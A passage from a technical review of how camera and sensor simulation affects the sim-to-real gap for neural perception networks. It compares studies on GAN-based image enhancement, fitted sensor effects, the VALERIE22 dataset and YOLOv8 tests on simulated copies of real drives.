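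The result for colour reversed when the images were used for training instead of testing. A network trained on GTAV images with matched white balance or brightness transferred to Cityscapes less faithfully than one trained on the original images. Elmquist and colleagues connect this with the variety of the dataset and the robustness of the network. Colour matching may bring the average image closer to Cityscapes but leave the network less prepared for images that differ from the average. Simulated images tuned for testing are not necessarily good for training.

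### The network that altered the scene

In both environments, EPE-GAN did better than any of these changes. It is a generative adversarial network, trained to alter simulated pictures until a second network can no longer distinguish them from real ones, and it changes textures as well as colours. In *Evaluating a GAN for enhancing camera simulation for robotics*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) found that a network trained on Cityscapes mislabelled large parts of GTAV's roads, probably because the asphalt looked different, and that EPE-GAN reduced these errors. They conclude that the appearance of the virtual world matters more than the fine detail of the camera model.

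The comparison does not fully separate the effect of the scene from that of the camera. For the laboratory, EPE-GAN was trained on 1,186 real images, so it could learn the look of the camera as well as the room. Unlike a camera model, it also cannot produce an image for a given exposure time or light level, and Elmquist and colleagues warn that such networks can add objects missing from the labels.

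The result for testing also depended on the network used to measure it. A network pretrained on Cityscapes gave more realistic results on plain GTAV images than on the altered ones. When Elmquist and colleagues retrained the same design, the altered images were 20 to 30 per cent closer to reality. They suspect that the first network was more robust because its makers had also trained it on a second street dataset and on coarsely labelled images. A robust network responds less to flaws in the simulation, so it is less useful for finding them.

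Training on the altered images cut the gap between simulated and real results to about a third. Some of that reduction may have come from the network doing worse on its own data, since it scored an mIoU of 69.9 per cent on its own test set, against 75.1 for the network trained on plain GTAV.

### Images with hardly any noise

Elmquist and colleagues found that noise and demosaicing hardly matter, but they tested this on images that neither changed much. They estimated the noise in their real images at less than half of one of the 256 brightness steps. The noise they added was about five times as strong, but still only 2.5 steps. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is eight times as strong as the noise they added. They say that realistic noise would probably not have changed these results, and that other tasks may be sensitive to other defects.

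The ablations rank the parts of a camera model for well-lit, fairly clean images. They have little bearing on dark roads, where changing the noise model used in training raised a detector's AP by several points. The exposure variant was also mild, since it slightly darkened images in which the detector could already detect the cones. No variant covered clipped highlights, a slow exposure controller or motion blur. A team that dropped noise from its simulator because of this study could still run daytime tests, but the simulator would be unsuitable for night tests.

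The two findings that stand out, on geometry and colour, fit other evidence better. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), a rendering tool and dataset for detecting industrial parts, reports that detection improved when the virtual camera had the same focal length and image centre as the real one. *SimWeaver* (2026), a simulator for training robots to handle soft objects, examined three depth cameras of the same model with exposure, gain and white balance fixed by hand. On white surfaces, one camera's average red value still drifted by about 29 steps within five seconds. Without random changes to colour and brightness in training, the robots failed every trial of all five tasks. These results measure robot task success, not detection, but with that much drift, a single fixed tint, such as the one Elmquist and colleagues applied, would be wrong part of the time.

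According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), simulators built for speed often use an ideal pinhole camera, and many add Gaussian noise of constant strength. For a wide-angle camera in good light, the ablations suggest correcting the lens model first. Nobody appears to have repeated these ablations with a different camera or with badly degraded images.

### Fitting sensor effects to a dataset

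Another way to find out which effects matter is to add them to simulated training images and see whether a detector improves on real ones. This measures performance on real images, whereas Elmquist and colleagues measure the gap between performance in simulation and in reality. For example, a detector that scores 0.90 in simulation and 0.75 in reality is better than one that scores 0.55 and 0.50, but its gap is larger.

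In *Modeling Camera Effects*, Carlson and colleagues added their camera effects at random strengths to rendered street scenes, trained Faster R-CNN on the images and tested it on KITTI. They chose the ranges by trying wider and wider ones and keeping those that gave high scores and realistic pictures, rather than by fitting the effects to KITTI's camera. The table shows the gain in AP for cars when they trained on 2,975 images.

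| Effects added | Virtual KITTI | GTA |
|---|---|---|
| Chromatic aberration | 6.48 | 2.09 |
| Blur | 5.12 | 2.34 |
| Exposure | 2.77 | 1.12 |
| Noise | 4.00 | 1.26 |
| Colour shift | 3.99 | 1.78 |
| All five | 7.28 | 4.41 |

The gains from using each effect alone on Virtual KITTI add up to 22.4 points, three times the gain from using all five together. If each effect had closed a separate part of the gap to KITTI, the combined gain should have been closer to that sum. More likely, any one of them stops the detector from relying on the unnaturally clean look of rendered images. That would also explain why noise helped here but made no difference in the laboratory. Adding an effect to the training images can help even if the real images don't contain it.

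The follow-up, *Sensor Transfer* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018), did fit the effects to real data. Small networks set the strength of each effect, and training adjusts them until the altered game images resemble a real dataset in style. "Style" here means which features of a pretrained network tend to occur together, regardless of their position in the image. The team fitted one version to KITTI and one to Cityscapes and added the altered images to 10,000 unaltered ones. The scores are AP for cars.

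| Images added to the training set | Tested on KITTI | Tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.01 | 30.13 |
| Effects of random strength | 48.94 | 34.89 |
| Effects fitted to the real dataset | 52.67 | 35.48 |
| CycleGAN | 48.75 | 29.30 |
| UNIT | 51.21 | 28.05 |
| MUNIT | 45.50 | 26.20 |

On KITTI, random effects lost two points, while fitted effects gained 1.7. On Cityscapes, random effects gained 4.8 points and fitted effects gained 5.4. The random ranges had worked in the earlier study. Carlson and colleagues think the ranges failed this time because they had been chosen on daytime images, while half of the new game images showed night.

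EPE-GAN's success does not extend to all image-altering networks. CycleGAN, UNIT and MUNIT, older networks of the same general kind, mostly lowered the scores. Carlson and colleagues observed that these networks lost spatial detail, whereas EPE-GAN's designers set out to prevent artefacts and content changes.

The fitted values are modest. Under the formula in *Sensor Transfer*, the exposure shift learned for Cityscapes changes a mid-grey pixel of 128 to about 113, and the one for KITTI changes it to about 132. The values barely vary from image to image, so each version is close to one fixed setting. They are not reliable measurements of a camera, though. Carlson and colleagues suggest that the blue tint was stronger for KITTI because its pictures contain more sky. If so, the fitted tint partly reflects the streets rather than the sensor. The same risk applies to any method that tunes a camera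 model on pictures of different scenes, including the colour matching between GTAV and Cityscapes.

### VALERIE22 and its sensor model

*VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) starts earlier in the pipeline, rendering German-looking streets with physical light values and no upper limit on brightness. It then applies noise, automatic exposure, a gamma curve, chromatic aberration and blur, with settings adjusted to imitate Cityscapes. The sensor model comes from *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation* (Hagn and Grau, 2022). Hagn's dissertation, *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, describes a measure of the distance between datasets that he used to set the sensor model's parameters, and reports that this reduced the gap to real images.

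Grau and Hagn trained the same pixel-labelling network separately on VALERIE22 and three other synthetic datasets, then tested each version on five real datasets. VALERIE22 gave the best results on BDD100K, Cityscapes and an Indian driving dataset. It beat SynPeDS on Cityscapes even though SynPeDS was designed to resemble Cityscapes. On Mapillary Vistas, which has many North American scenes, it did worse than on the other real datasets but still much better than Synscapes.

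The four datasets differ in their streets, 3D models and rendering as well as their cameras, so this ranking compares whole datasets and doesn't show how much the sensor model contributed. Training on the same VALERIE22 scenes with the sensor model switched off would isolate its effect.

### Ready-made detectors on copied scenes

In 2024, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, compared object detection on real and simulated footage in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*. They ran two sizes of YOLOv8, both trained on ordinary COCO photographs, on five KITTI drives and on the computer-generated copies of those drives in Virtual KITTI 2. They also filmed a crossroads in Eindhoven in four conditions and rebuilt it in a game engine. They scored the detectors by average precision (AP) at a loose overlap threshold of 0.25.

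| Scene | Small model, real | Small model, simulated | Large model, real | Large model, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, crowded town | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| KITTI, busy road junction | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| KITTI, standing at a junction | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| KITTI, forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| KITTI, motorway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Eindhoven, day | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
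| Eindhoven, day, rain | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Eindhoven, night | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Eindhoven, night, rain | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The large model outscores the small one in every row, on both real and simulated data, so the simulation ranks the two detectors correctly. This is a weak test because the models are so unequal. The simulation also correctly identifies the easiest and hardest KITTI drives. The scores themselves are less reliable, with errors of up to 0.15 on KITTI.

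In the crowded town, the large model missed 32 per cent of the labelled vehicles in the simulated images and 12 per cent in the real ones. This was partly because people had left many half-hidden cars unlabelled in the real images, while the game engine labelled almost everything. Some real cars were also missing from the simulated copies, and the virtual camera seemed to point slightly higher than the real one. A better sensor model would not fix any of these problems.

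Fokkinga and colleagues tested whether the averages differed by more than chance would explain, and most did. At the busy junction, the paired test found a statistically significant difference between the large model's averages, although both round to 0.50. The test assumes that video frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so it overstates how certain the differences are.

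The night results from Eindhoven matter most for camera simulation. Going from day to night lowered the detectors' scores by 0.03 on real images, but in simulation it lowered the small model's score by 0.19 and the large model's by 0.17. Rain at night then lowered the scores on real images by another 0.11 and 0.15, while the simulated scores rose slightly. The simulated night had street lamps, headlights, a glow around bright lights and motion blur, and Fokkinga and colleagues found that the detectors often missed distant cars in it. They think that real pictures in bad conditions contain noise and artefacts that the simulation lacks. However, missing noise would normally make a simulated night too easy, and this one was too hard, so the lighting or the exposure is a more likely cause. The real drop is also uncertain, because there were only 60 labelled real frames per condition. Running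 the detectors again with the simulated exposure raised, as a real camera would raise it after dark, would show how much of the error comes from the camera's exposure.
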